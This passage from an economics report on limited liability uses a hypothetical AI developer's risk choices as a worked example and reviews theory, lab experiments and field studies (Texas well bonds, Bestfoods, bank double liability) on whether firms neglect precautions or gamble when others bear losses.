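Going-concern value is the value of a firm's future profits, which its owners lose if it fails. It is the main reason a profitable company might avoid a gamble that its assets and debts would otherwise make attractive.

Let G be the developer's going-concern value, on top of its net worth of $100 billion. In billions of dollars, the safe strategy now gives the owners 110 + G, and the risky one gives them 0.98 × (120 + G). They choose the safe strategy if 0.02 × G is more than 7.6, that is, if G is above $380 billion. A developer with a going-concern value of $400 billion would therefore reject the risky strategy, even if its owners cared nothing about the victims.

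The $380 billion is the owners' gain from taking the risk, $7.6 billion, divided by the 2% probability of ruin. Going-concern value therefore discourages common failures much better than rare ones. Suppose the accident were a tenth as likely and ten times as costly, with a 0.2% chance of $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm would still be $20 billion, but the owners would now expect $119.76 billion from the risky strategy, $9.76 billion more than from the safe one. The going-concern value would have to be $4.88 trillion to deter them.

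Competition can reduce this protection. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models banks that can either invest prudently or gamble. When banks compete harder for deposits, their future profits shrink, which weakens their reason to be prudent. In the model, requiring banks to hold more capital discourages gambling by putting more of the owners' money at risk. But it also encourages gambling by making the bank less profitable, which lowers its franchise value (the banking term for going-concern value). Hellmann and colleagues conclude that capital rules work better when combined with limits on the interest banks may pay depositors, because those limits protect future profits.

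A valuable future can even encourage risk if the firm might lose it by being careful. Suppose the developer's going-concern value is $500 billion. The owners would ordinarily choose the safe strategy, which is worth $610 billion to them, over the risky one, which is worth $607.6 billion. But if playing safe created a 0.5% chance of losing the whole future business to a faster rival, the expected loss of $2.5 billion would exceed the $2.4 billion advantage, and the owners would prefer the risky strategy.

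### Managers who might lose their jobs

Managers often have more to lose from bankruptcy than shareholders do, because shareholders can spread their money across many companies while an executive depends on one job. Jensen and Meckling note that managers may avoid a risk that would benefit the owners when bankruptcy would mean losing a well-paid position, seeing their specialized skills lose value, or struggling to find other work.

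How much this matters depends on how the firm pays them. Consider a chief executive who owns 1% of the developer and cares only about average outcomes. The risky strategy increases the expected value of her shares by $76 million, so with a 2% chance of bankruptcy she would refuse it only if losing her job were worse for her than losing $3.8 billion. An executive who owned 0.01% of the company would gain $760,000 on average, and would refuse if losing his job were worse for him than losing $38 million. A salaried manager may therefore be safer for the public than a founder with a large shareholding, although firms often give managers shares to make them act in the owners' interest.

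Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010) study how to pay a manager who has limited liability and whose efforts to prevent large but infrequent losses can't be observed. Under the best contract, the manager is paid only after a long enough period without a loss. Any loss suspends the payments, and repeated losses shrink the firm. This would give managers a strong reason to be careful, but the contract is designed for a principal who bears the losses and so wants to prevent them. Shareholders have much less reason to write such a contract if victims would bear most of the losses from a catastrophe.

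### Gambling for resurrection

Firms close to failure have the strongest incentive to take risks, because their owners have little left to lose and their going-concern value may already be gone.

Suppose a developer has assets of $90 billion and owes $100 billion, due in a year. A safe strategy would earn $5 billion, which would all go to the creditors. A risky strategy has a 10% chance of earning $60 billion and a 90% chance of losing $40 billion, for an average loss of $30 billion. But if it succeeds, the owners will keep $50 billion after paying the debt, so it is worth $5 billion to them on average, while the safe strategy is worth nothing. Choosing the risky strategy, which economists call gambling for resurrection, reduces the creditors' expected recovery from $95 billion to $55 billion.

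In the model of Gollier and colleagues, a firm starts taking the largest possible risk before it is insolvent, while its value is still positive. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), which studies automated decision-makers that must survive on a limited budget, shows why with a toy problem. The agent can take a certain gain of 1 or flip a coin to win or lose 10. The flip is worse on average, but in a single round it is the better choice for an agent that starts with less than 8 and doesn't have to account for losses beyond its budget. With a budget of 5, the safe choice leaves 6 and the flip leaves an average of 7.5. An agent that starts with more than 8 would bear enough of a loss that the certain gain is better.

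A Delaware judge gave a more realistic example in a 1991 decision, summarized in Casebriefs' *Credit Lyonnais Bank Nederland, N.v. v. Pathe Communications Corp*. A company owes its bondholders $12 million, and its only asset is a $51 million court judgment that the losing side has appealed. Because the appeal court might reduce or overturn the judgment, it is worth about $15.5 million on average. The other side offers to settle for $17.55 million. The offer is good for the company as a whole, and the bondholders want to take it because it pays them in full.

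The shareholders would get $5.55 million from the settlement. If the company refused and won the appeal outright, they would get $39 million. They do better by refusing if the chance of winning outright is above about 14%, and an average value of $15.5 million is consistent with a chance of up to 30%. This conflict arises even though the company is still solvent on paper. The judge used the example to argue that directors of a company near insolvency should consider the whole enterprise, not only its shareholders.

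A failing firm may also neglect safe improvements. Jensen and Meckling cite work by Stewart Myers showing that the owners of an indebted firm may reject a profitable project because the gains would go to its creditors. Suppose the developer with $90 billion of assets could spend $5 billion repairing a system and prevent $8 billion of losses. The repair would be worthwhile, but the owners would refuse to put up the money because the firm would still owe more than it had, and the creditors would take the benefit.

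### A bank model with the opposite result

Barik and Chakrabarty (2025) claim in *Can Limited Liability Increase Stability for Banks* that a bank with limited liability holds fewer risky assets than one without it. This claim contradicts most of the theory above, so its assumptions should be examined closely.

In the model, a bank divides its money between a safe account and a risky bond. It starts with wealth of 1 and ends the period with wealth X. Without limited liability, the bank maximizes the average of X. With limited liability, its payoff is max(F, X), where F is the level of wealth at which the bank goes bankrupt (0.75 in the numerical example). This payoff has the same convex shape as the owners' payoff in the developer example, but with the floor at 0.75 instead of zero.

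However, the bank in Barik and Chakrabarty's model does not maximize that payoff. Because the payoff has a corner at F, they replace it with a smooth function that is easier to solve, a power of X. The best fit over their chosen range, from 0 to 1.2, is X^0.1821. This function is concave, whereas the original payoff is convex, so it describes a bank that is strongly averse to risk. They find that this bank is more cautious than one that is indifferent to risk.

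Replacing the true payoff with the power function can reverse the owners' choice. Suppose the bank can keep its wealth of 1 for certain, or take an 80% chance of 1.15 and a 20% chance of 0.4, which also averages 1. Under the true payoff, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1.15 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 1.07, so the owners prefer it. Under the power function, it is worth about 0.99, so they reject it. The approximation is worst where limited liability matters. If wealth falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the true payoff stays at 0.75, but the power function drops from about 0.85 to 0.66, as though the owners still suffered from losses beyond bankruptcy.

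The comparison also could not have shown limited liability increasing the bank's holding of the risky bond, because the bank without limited liability already holds the most the model allows, 83% of its portfolio. With the true convex payoff, limited liability would probably leave the bank at that limit.

*Does Limited Liability Reduce Leveraged Risk?* (Barik and Chakrabarty, 2022), an earlier paper by the same two mathematicians, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. In one of its models, a bank wants to reach a target return with as little risk as possible. Limited liability removes the owners' worst losses from the calculation, which makes every portfolio look more profitable to them, so they can reach the target with a safer one. This reasoning is valid for owners who stop once they have earned enough, but owners who want as much as they can get would continue to seek higher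 payoffs.

Their other model lets the bank maximize its return, subject to a ceiling on risk. They show that the portfolio chosen under limited liability has a true average return no higher than the one chosen without it, and infer that it contains fewer risky loans. But a lower average return does not imply lower risk. The AI developer's risky strategy averages −$0.4 billion and its safe one $10 billion, yet its owners choose the risky one because of the 2% chance that somebody else will have to pay.

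## Laboratory experiments on people whose losses are capped

Theory predicts that people take less care and more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Researchers can rarely settle this with company records, because firms with little to lose differ from richer ones in many other ways. In a laboratory, they can offer people the same choice and change only who pays when things go wrong. In most of the experiments below, this changed behavior, but by much less than theory predicts for people who care only about their own money.

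### Paying to prevent an accident

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) report the closest test of Shavell's model in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, published in a journal in 2014. They ran six versions of the experiment at the Max Planck Institute of Economics in Jena, each with 30 students from the city's university. Every student earned 40 tokens, worth about €6.67, by doing sums, and then made decisions as a firm in two sets of five rounds. Each round carried a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out another student's money. The firm could cut that chance to 1% by paying one token.

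The versions combined three liability rules with two sizes of harm. With no liability, the firm never paid for an accident. Under strict liability it always paid, up to what it had left, and under negligence it paid only if it had skipped the precaution in that round. The victim could lose either 30 tokens, which the firm could always repay, or 50, which it could never repay in full. The table gives the average share of rounds in which students bought the precaution.

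| Liability rule | Victim loses 30 (firm can pay) | Victim loses 50 (firm cannot pay in full) | Predicted for selfish students |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% | 100% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% | 100% |

Liability clearly increased precaution, but the firm's inability to pay in full made no significant difference under either liability rule. Shavell's theory predicts this result, so it is not evidence against the judgment-proof problem. The precaution cost one token and cut the chance of an accident by four percentage points, so under strict liability it was worth buying for anyone with more than 25 tokens to lose. Under negligence the threshold was 20. The students always had at least 35, so a selfish student should have bought the precaution whether the victim stood to lose 30 tokens or 50.

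The result therefore fits the prediction that harm beyond a firm's means has no effect on its precautions, but it is weak evidence. With only 30 students in each version, the researchers could easily have missed a true difference of 15 percentage points. They also did not test the firms that the theory predicts will be careless, which are those with too little to lose for precautions to be worthwhile. Students with 15 tokens would be predicted not to buy the precaution under either rule, and students with 22 to buy it under negligence but not under strict liability.

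*Efficiency of sharing liability rules* (Garcia, Jacob and Lambert, 2021) tested firms too poor to pay their share of the harm. In the experiment, two firms jointly cause pollution, and each can spend money to reduce it. The harm is certain, and each firm owes half of it but never pays more than its assets. As in Shavell's model, a firm with few enough assets is predicted to spend nothing. The insolvent firms did invest too little in reducing pollution.

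They also found that a solvent firm paired with an insolvent one invested too much, both when it owed only its own half and when it also had to cover whatever its partner could not pay. Society did better under the first rule if at least one firm was insolvent. If both could pay, the second rule worked better, although in theory the two rules should then have had the same effect.

### Sharing losses with a group

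Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013), in *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, studied 112 undergraduates in Magdeburg. In each round, a student received €1.50, risked losing €1 of it, and could spend up to 50 cents on prevention. Each cent cut the chance of the loss by two percentage points, so spending all 50 cents eliminated the risk.

In one version, students bore their own losses, and each cent they spent on prevention saved them two cents on average. Anyone who was not risk-seeking should therefore have spent the full amount. In another, groups of four split all their losses equally, so each cent spent on prevention saved the spender only half a cent on average, and a selfish student should have spent nothing.

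Students who bore their own losses spent 88% of the maximum on average, while those who shared losses spent 57%. Sharing losses therefore made people less careful, but the gap was 31 percentage points instead of the predicted 100.

Each version of the experiment lasted ten rounds, and in the group version the proportion of students spending nothing rose from about 10% in the first round to about 30% in the last. Students also tended to spend less after other members of their group had suffered losses, perhaps because they suspected those members of being careless.

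Füllbrunn and Neugebauer argue that the students felt responsible for the losses they imposed on others. Their main evidence is that students in the group version spent more on prevention after suffering a loss themselves. But students who bore their own losses reacted even more strongly. Students in the group version could also have had a selfish reason to spend more. Someone who had spent 30 cents, and then learned that 40 would have prevented the loss, could see that another 10 cents would have saved her 25. Some of the extra spending may therefore have come from self-interest rather than a sense of responsibility.

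### When people believe the risk is small

In the standard account, someone with limited liability knows the odds and takes the risk because other people will bear much of the loss. But she may also persuade herself that the risk is small. Psychologists call this a motivated belief, one held partly because it is convenient. It lets her profit from a gamble that might hurt others and still think of herself as decent.

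Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2021), in *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability*, tried to measure how much of the extra risk comes from such beliefs. They recruited 286 people in Berlin and analyzed the decisions of the 143 who acted as investors. In each round, an investor had €8 and saw a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds. An investment succeeded if most of the dots were red. There was no time to count the dots, so investors had to guess how likely success was. They stated this estimate and decided how much to invest.

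A successful investment earned a profit of 75 cents per euro. If the investment failed, an investor with full liability lost everything she had put in, while an investor with limited liability lost only 25 cents per euro and another participant lost the other 75 cents. An investor who cared only about her own average payoff should therefore have invested if the chance of success was above 57% under full liability, or above 25% under limited liability.

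The same people made decisions under both rules, with grids that contained the same number of red dots in different patterns. On average, they invested 28% of their money under full liability and 43% when a single stranger shared the loss. Their average estimate of the chance of success also rose, from 44% to 50%. After adjusting for differences between the groups and the grids they saw, Bosch-Rosa and colleagues put the increases at about 13 percentage points for investment and 4 for the estimated chance of success.

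The researchers used the dots to separate the effect of incentives from the effect of beliefs. More red dots made people more optimistic but did not change who paid for a failure, so the researchers could estimate how optimism alone affected investment. Each additional percentage point of optimism raised investment by about 1.1 points. Limited liability raised optimism by 3.7 points, so motivated beliefs explain about 4 of the 12 points of extra investment in the combined estimate, or about a third. The other 8 points came from incentives.

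Another version kept the investor's payoffs the same, but nobody else lost money when an investment failed. Investors then put in about 11 points more than under full liability but were no more optimistic. When a stranger could lose money, they put in about 15 points more. The possibility of hurting someone seems to have made them invest more because it gave them a reason to convince themselves that the investment would succeed.

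This surprising result rests on only 54 investors. *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard* (Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann, 2023), a later version of the paper, shows that the treatment without a victim always came straight after the one with a victim. Practice or fatigue might explain some of the difference. However, the participants also made some investments with known odds, in the same order, and they invested less in those when they could hurt someone. This suggests that they cared about the victims, and that vague odds gave them an excuse to invest anyway.

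Other evidence on beliefs is mixed. Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa (2019) report experiments in which limited liability increased risk-taking but did not change investors' beliefs. Yet the 2023 paper describes work by the same pair, also from 2019, as detecting motivated beliefs among participants with social preferences, meaning people who care about what others receive. These findings could be consistent if only such people need to justify their risk-taking to themselves.

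If motivated beliefs also occur in companies, asking managers to estimate the risk honestly would not reveal the problem, because they would believe their own answers. In the Berlin sessions that paid up to €2 per treatment for accurate estimates, Bosch-Rosa and colleagues detected no difference in stated beliefs, though larger rewards might have had more effect. Sincere optimism could also partly explain why an AI developer and a regulator disagree about how dangerous a product is.

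### Guilt, mistakes and small stakes

The students in Jena bought the precaution in about half of the rounds even when they would never have to pay for an accident. Guilt towards the victims could plausibly explain this. Without liability, students who rated themselves as more selfish were less likely to buy the precaution, by about 16 percentage points for each step on a seven-point scale. Under liability, this relationship disappeared. Liability therefore seems to have worked mainly by making the more selfish students buy the precaution more often.

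Misunderstanding explains less of the students' behavior. Every student in Jena had to answer test questions correctly before starting, and their behavior changed little with practice. Angelova and colleagues estimated that students acted against their own preferences by mistake about 15% of the time. After allowing for such mistakes, they estimated that about 41% of the students still preferred to pay for the precaution when they had no liability. In Magdeburg, students who bore their own losses came within 12 percentage points of the prediction for selfish players, while those who shared their losses missed it by 57, so confusion alone is unlikely to explain the larger gap.

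Weak incentives probably mattered a lot. A token was worth 17 cents, and a decision in Jena had only a one-in-four chance of counting toward pay, because the researchers paid for one of the two sets of rounds and chose half of the students to be firms. Protecting a stranger therefore cost about 4 cents on average. People might be much less generous if the precaution cost them a month's salary.

Small stakes may also explain why students who were liable still skipped about a third of the precautions. Under strict liability with the smaller harm, buying the precaution raised a student's average payoff by only a fifth of a token, or about 3 cents, even in a round that counted. Guilt cannot explain the skipped precautions, since it would have made students more careful.

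Other experiments also suggest that people respond to more than their own payoffs. In *Several liability with sequential care*, two players decide one after the other how much to spend on preventing a harm, and one of them may be unable to pay for the damage. The first player spends much more than theory predicts. *Laws and Norms* compares strict liability, negligence and no law, with some participants facing penalties too weak to deter them. It concludes that liability rules strengthen people's concern for others. If so, a legal duty to pay might encourage some care even in a firm that could not pay in full.

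But guilt towards victims doesn't explain every result. In *Fines versus Damages*, Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2024) made participants pay the same amount after an accident, either as damages or as a fine. Participants invested less in preventing accidents when they faced fines that went to a good cause than when they faced damages. Guilt should have led them to take more care under fines, because a fine normally leaves the victim uncompensated. Perhaps people felt better about causing an accident when their money would do some good.

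### From students to companies

These experiments provide good evidence of cause and effect because the researchers decided who would bear the losses. In Berlin and Magdeburg they also observed the same people under different rules. But we can learn little about companies from the size of the effects.

Participants could lose only money they had received in the experiment, so even "full liability" in a laboratory has a low cap. Students in Jena earned €8.65 on average, and participants in Berlin earned €38. Nobody faced personal ruin or a tiny chance of a harm many times larger than their means. The worst accident in Jena destroyed 50 tokens when the firm had up to 40, whereas the AI developer in the earlier examples could pay for only a tenth of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

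The Magdeburg and Berlin experiments also differ from bankruptcy because participants still paid a quarter of every additional euro they lost. Unlike a bankrupt firm's owners, they always had some reason to prefer a smaller loss. The experiments therefore test whether people take more risk when they share losses, but not whether they stop caring about the size of a catastrophe.

Companies also make decisions differently from students working alone. A board or safety team might stop a manager from fooling herself, or everyone might come to share her optimism. Investors and competitors might press her to take risks she would otherwise refuse. The experiments include hardly any of this, although the Berlin researchers did test whether people become more careless when many strangers split the losses. Participants invested about as much as when a single stranger paid, and were about equally optimistic.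 The Magdeburg experiment may be more relevant to an industry, since participants became less careful over ten rounds as they saw others' losses mount.

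## Field studies of polluters, oil producers and banks

When a court or legislature changes who pays for a firm's losses, economists can compare the firms affected with similar firms that were not. These comparisons can reveal more about companies than laboratory experiments do. Some studies measure harm to outsiders, such as polluted ground and abandoned oil wells, to see whether firms neglect precautions. Others look at how banks and oil companies invest, to see whether owners gamble with their creditors' money.

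### Hazardous work in small firms

A large company can escape a liability without going bankrupt if it leaves the dangerous work to a small company with little to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs of this in American industry, focusing on hazards such as carcinogens, which may cause disease decades after a worker's exposure. Because claims come so late, a large firm has time to hand the work to a small one, which can pay out its profits and close before anyone falls ill.

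Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s made liability claims a bigger threat to firms. Ringleb and Wiggins compared industries with more and less hazardous work to see whether small corporations had multiplied faster in the hazardous ones. They estimated that the incentive to evade liability increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

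This is a large effect, but the comparison is fairly weak. Hazardous industries differ from safe ones in many ways, and other things changed besides liability. For example, Congress created a federal workplace safety regulator in 1970, and small firms may have been trying to avoid its inspectors rather than future lawsuits. We also can't tell from a count of small corporations whether they were less careful than the large firms they replaced.

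Barney, Edwards and Ringleb report a similar pattern in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*. Where employees' exposure to hazardous materials created a legal threat, firms were more likely to outsource parts of their production, and small firms did more of the industry's work. This supports the earlier finding but is not fully independent of it, since the two studies share an author and their research questions are almost the same.

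### Texas makes oil producers post bonds

Oil and gas wells provide a better test. An operator is supposed to plug a well when it stops producing, because an unplugged well can leak methane, oil or brine. Plugging costs money and earns nothing, so an operator with few assets may prefer to close the company and leave the well unplugged, as an "orphan". Texas Public Radio's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells that spew methane* (2025) explains that taxpayers pay when a Texas operator goes out of business before shutting down its wells.

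A 2001 Texas law required every well operator to give the state financial security, usually a bond. A bond is a promise by an insurer or similar company to pay the state, up to a fixed sum, if the operator fails to plug its wells. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, premiums depended on the operator's safety history and its ability to cover environmental costs. A careless or poorly funded operator would therefore have to pay for some of its risk in advance.

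Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of the new bond requirement. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the state's oil industry, assigns each operator a month in which to renew its annual license. The requirement took effect in March 2002 and applied to each operator from its next renewal. Some firms therefore had to post a bond almost a year before others, for reasons unrelated to how they ran their wells. Boomhower found that firms with different renewal months had similar output and numbers of leases, and saw no sign that firms had manipulated their renewal dates.

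The data cover more than 8,000 operators, most of them tiny. A fifth had annual revenue below about $27,000, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05 million. These small firms were much more likely to leave the industry when the rule was introduced. The table shows the percentage of firms that left each year, with years running from March to February.

| Firm size | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
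|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

In Boomhower's main estimates, which control for oil prices and the time of year, the exit rate across all firms rose by about five or six percentage points, from about ten percent. It then fell below its level before the rule, so the rule may have hastened the departure of some firms that would have left soon anyway.

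Production fell much less than the number of firms. When small operators became subject to the rule, their output dropped by about 5% relative to operators that had not yet renewed their licenses. The same calculation for the three years before and after gave a drop of only 1%, which could easily be chance. Leases tended to change hands in the month of an operator's renewal and the two months before it, as you would expect if firms were selling up to avoid posting a bond. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

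Before the rule, firms that left the industry orphaned about 0.08 wells for every lease they had operated. Afterwards, that rate fell to about 0.025, and the total fell from about 16 orphaned wells a month to about 3. Almost all of the decline came from the smallest 80% of firms, whose rate fell by about two-thirds. The largest firms had orphaned few wells to begin with, and their rate did not change by a statistically significant amount. Violations of the state's rules also fell, by about 23%.

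The evidence on exits and production is stronger than the environmental evidence, which comes from comparing all operators before and after the rule. Oil prices rose after 2003, and higher prices give operators less reason to abandon old wells. But the fall in orphaned wells among small firms is about the same size when Boomhower uses only the twelve months on either side of the change, so rising prices probably don't explain most of the fall.

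The reason the record improved is less certain. Careless firms may have left, or the firms that stayed may have become more careful. Either would help people living near the wells, but only greater care by the same firm would directly confirm Shavell's prediction about precautions. Some firms that would have plugged their wells may also have left because they could not raise the money for a bond. Their departure would be a drawback of the policy, not evidence of a judgment-proof problem.

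The rule achieved this even though the bonds were small. McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III* lists the required bond as $25,000 for an operator with one to ten wells, which is $2,500 a well for an operator with ten. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of the 13 states studied, bonds were too low to cover the average cost of plugging an orphaned well.

A bond that covers only part of the cost of plugging a well leaves the operator with some reason to walk away, and some operators in Texas still do. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* describes how a well-funded company drills a well and sells it to a smaller one when the profits decline. After three or four sales, the well belongs to someone who can't afford to plug it and never intended to. The larger company has passed on the liability along with the well, much as Ringleb and Wiggins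 thought manufacturers were doing with hazardous work.

### The Bestfoods decision

The companies in Texas were mostly small and independent. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied subsidiaries, many of them owned by large corporations. They used a US Supreme Court decision that changed how much of a subsidiary's clean-up costs its parent might have to pay.

The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. Clean-ups cost $43 million on average, and some cost far more. The law does not define an operator precisely, so federal appeals courts, each of which covers a group of states, developed different tests for when a parent company was liable. Some courts could hold a parent liable if it controlled its subsidiary or merely had the power to, while others did so only if they could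 pierce the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent now had to pay only if it had operated the polluting facility itself or if the veil could be pierced under the ordinary rules. Appointing the subsidiary's directors or approving its budget was not enough.

Suppose a subsidiary has $20 million of assets and might face a $43 million clean-up. New equipment costing $1 million would make the clean-up four percentage points less likely. If the parent had to pay the whole bill, the equipment would cut its expected loss by $1.72 million, so it would buy the equipment. After *Bestfoods*, the parent could lose only the $20 million subsidiary. The equipment would then cut the parent's expected loss by $0.8 million, which is less than the equipment costs, so the parent wouldn't buy it.

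Akey and Appel tested whether parents reacted this way by comparing plants in regions where the decision gave parents new protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. They used reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Many parents had plants in both kinds of region, so in their main estimates Akey and Appel could compare plants owned by the same company in the same year, and plants that used the same chemicals.

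According to Akey and Appel, the decision increased toxic ground pollution by 5–9% over the following five years. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the decision, showed no increase. The study also found no significant change in air or water pollution, which Superfund enforcement rarely covered. These checks make it unlikely that the result came from a regional boom or a general loss of interest in the environment.

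The extra pollution seems to have come from neglected precautions rather than higher production. Plants became at least 15% less likely to improve a production process to reduce pollution, for example by modifying equipment. Their use of cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping and maintenance schedules, did not change, and neither did output or employment. These results fit Shavell's prediction that a cap on losses weakens precaution. They provide no evidence for his other prediction, that firms will do more of a dangerous activity. This may be because the cost of preventing ground pollution depends little on how much a plant produces.

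Akey and Appel split the plants by a credit score based on how promptly they paid their suppliers, and the increase in pollution appeared only in the half with lower scores. The theory predicts this, because a parent's protection matters only when its subsidiary can't pay. The increase was also larger when the parent was in financial difficulty, already had environmental liabilities, or had executives whose pay rose more with the volatility of the company's shares. Akey and Appel warn that plants in the two kinds of region differed in other ways within these smaller groups, so these comparisons are less reliable than the main one.

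Investors may have noticed the change too. Around the oral arguments, shares in parents with more plants in the affected regions rose by about 1% relative to shares in other parents. The decision itself had no such effect, perhaps because investors already expected it. The subsidiaries' finances also seem to have worsened, as the proportion with high-risk credit scores rose by about a percentage point from an average of 4.3%.

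The pollution figure has a serious weakness. Akey and Appel measured pollution as the logarithm of one plus the number of pounds, because nearly 85% of the observations showed no ground pollution and zero has no logarithm. Their 5–9% is the change in this logarithm divided by its average, not a 5–9% rise in pounds. On this scale, an increase from nothing to 1,000 pounds at a plant counts ten times as much as an increase from 10,000 to 20,000.

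A Poisson regression avoids this problem by estimating the change in average pounds directly. It gives a fall of about 5% instead of a rise when applied to Akey and Appel's own data in the simplest version of their comparison. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 25%, so the data cannot show whether total pollution went up or down, and the estimate does not refute their result.

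The finding on process improvements does not depend on this choice, because it is based only on whether a plant made an improvement. It is therefore the better evidence that parent companies became less careful when they had less to lose.

### Bankers with more or less to lose

The history of American banking offers a way to study how owners' potential losses affect the risks they choose. Before the 1930s, many bank shareholders had "double liability". If the bank failed, someone holding a share with a face value of $100 lost the share and could owe up to another $100 to help repay depositors. Owners therefore had more to lose, but their losses were still capped. Federal law imposed the rule on national banks, while each state set its own rule for the banks it chartered.

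Esty (1998), in *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking*, compared banks under stricter and looser shareholder liability rules in the early twentieth century. Banks whose shareholders could owe more had less volatile shares and kept less of their money in risky assets. They were also less likely to add risky assets when their net worth fell, which suggests that the extra liability discouraged gambling for resurrection.

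Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared state-chartered banks over a longer period, from the 1890s to 1930. In calm times, banks in states with double liability took less risk than those in states where shareholders could lose only their investment. The difference disappeared during widespread financial distress. One possible reason is that a general crisis leaves shareholders too poor to pay the second $100, so the threat no longer matters much.

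The main weakness of both studies is that legislatures chose these rules. A state that worried about bank failures might have adopted double liability and also inspected its banks more strictly. Cautious investors might have preferred banks in such states. Stricter inspections or more cautious owners could then explain some of the apparent effect of liability.

In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when bank managers' personal liability depended partly on when they had married. Traditionally, a wife's property passed to her husband, so his creditors could take it. New laws protected the property of women who married after the laws passed. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have different amounts to lose because one had married a few years later than the other.

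Banks whose managers had married under the new laws had more debt relative to their capital. They were more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing loans that borrowers could not repay. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effect was largest when the wife brought a lot of money to the marriage, which strongly suggests that the difference in liability was responsible. Koudijs and colleagues found no sign that the extra risk-taking increased investment in the surrounding county.

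Bankers who married later may have differed from those who married earlier, for instance by being younger, but age alone would not easily explain why the wife's wealth mattered so much. This is probably the best evidence that people who run a firm take more risk when they personally have less to lose. However, it comes from managers of small banks rather than shareholders of large companies, and a nineteenth-century banker who lost his wife's fortune felt the loss far more directly than most investors would today.

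### Oil companies near distress

Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found that oil and gas companies took less risk as they approached bankruptcy. If owners liked to gamble when they had little left to lose, we would expect the opposite.

Oil producers are useful for studying this question because outsiders can see how risky their investments are. Gilje examined how firms divided their spending between drilling in known fields and exploring for new ones, which is much more likely to find nothing. Comparing financially weak firms with strong ones would be misleading, because earlier risky investments might have caused the weakness. He therefore used changes in leverage, or debt relative to assets, that came from outside the firm. As companies moved closer to distress, they shifted away from risky investment.

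Lenders seem to be an important part of the explanation. Gilje found that the reduction in risk was most common among firms with bank loans, debt due soon, and tighter financial covenants. A lender whose loan falls due next year can refuse to renew it if the company starts gambling. Financial covenants let a bank step in when a company's debts grow too large relative to its earnings, even if it has not missed a payment. Jensen and Meckling doubted that covenants could cover every decision a manager might make, but these results suggest that lenders can discourage gambling without writing rules against specific risks such as exploratory drilling.

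Managers could produce the same result to protect their own jobs, which they may lose in a bankruptcy. Gormley and Matsa (2011) offer some evidence for this in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, a study of companies that used chemicals newly identified as carcinogens and so could face large claims from their workers. The typical company responded by buying unrelated businesses with healthy cash flows, which made bankruptcy less likely. This protected managers' jobs but did little for shareholders, who could have diversified more cheaply by buying shares in other companies.

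Gilje's result shows what happens when someone can resist the incentive to gamble, not that the incentive is absent. The firms in the study were approaching distress, and many still had valuable reserves and future profits to protect. The theory predicts that the temptation is strongest once a firm is insolvent, but by then its lenders may have taken control.

Lenders' influence can also lead firms to make worse investment decisions. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) examined individual projects at 69 oil and gas companies. Those with a lot of debt finished projects early, especially before renegotiating their loans, even though this reduced the projects' long-run value. They probably did so because a completed well makes better collateral. There is no reason to expect that satisfying lenders in this way protects anyone else.

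Other research is divided on whether financially weak firms gamble. Akey and Appel cite several studies that support the theory, including Eisdorfer (2008), and several that contradict it, including Andrade and Kaplan (1998).

### Carelessness and gambling compared

There is stronger evidence that firms neglect precautions when others will bear the harm than that they deliberately gamble as they approach failure. The Texas and *Bestfoods* studies both have weaknesses, but different ones, and their results support the same conclusion.

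The studies of gambling appear to contradict each other partly because they test different things. The bank studies mostly test whether owners and managers with less at stake take more risk, and it seems they do. Gilje tests whether the same firm takes more risk as it gets financially weaker. A weaker firm's owners have less to lose, but its lenders also watch it more closely. Trout similarly lists financial distress and the inability to pay damages as separate reasons a firm might take the wrong amount of care.

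The difference between creditors may explain most of the pattern, because firms seem to take the most risk when the people who could lose money or be harmed are least able to stop them. The oil companies in Gilje's study borrowed from banks that could read their accounts and refuse further credit. The depositors of a small New England bank had less information and less influence over its loans. People living above contaminated ground had made no agreement with the polluter.

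This could also explain why parent companies in financial difficulty reacted more strongly to *Bestfoods*, while oil companies in difficulty became more cautious. A struggling company that cancels a risky well pleases its bank. If it cancels some pollution equipment, it saves cash that it can use to repay the bank, and the neighbors bear the harm. Akey and Appel suggest a similar interpretation of their results and cite research finding that financial distress affects worker safety. This remains a hypothesis, because none of these studies measured both kinds of behavior in the same companies.

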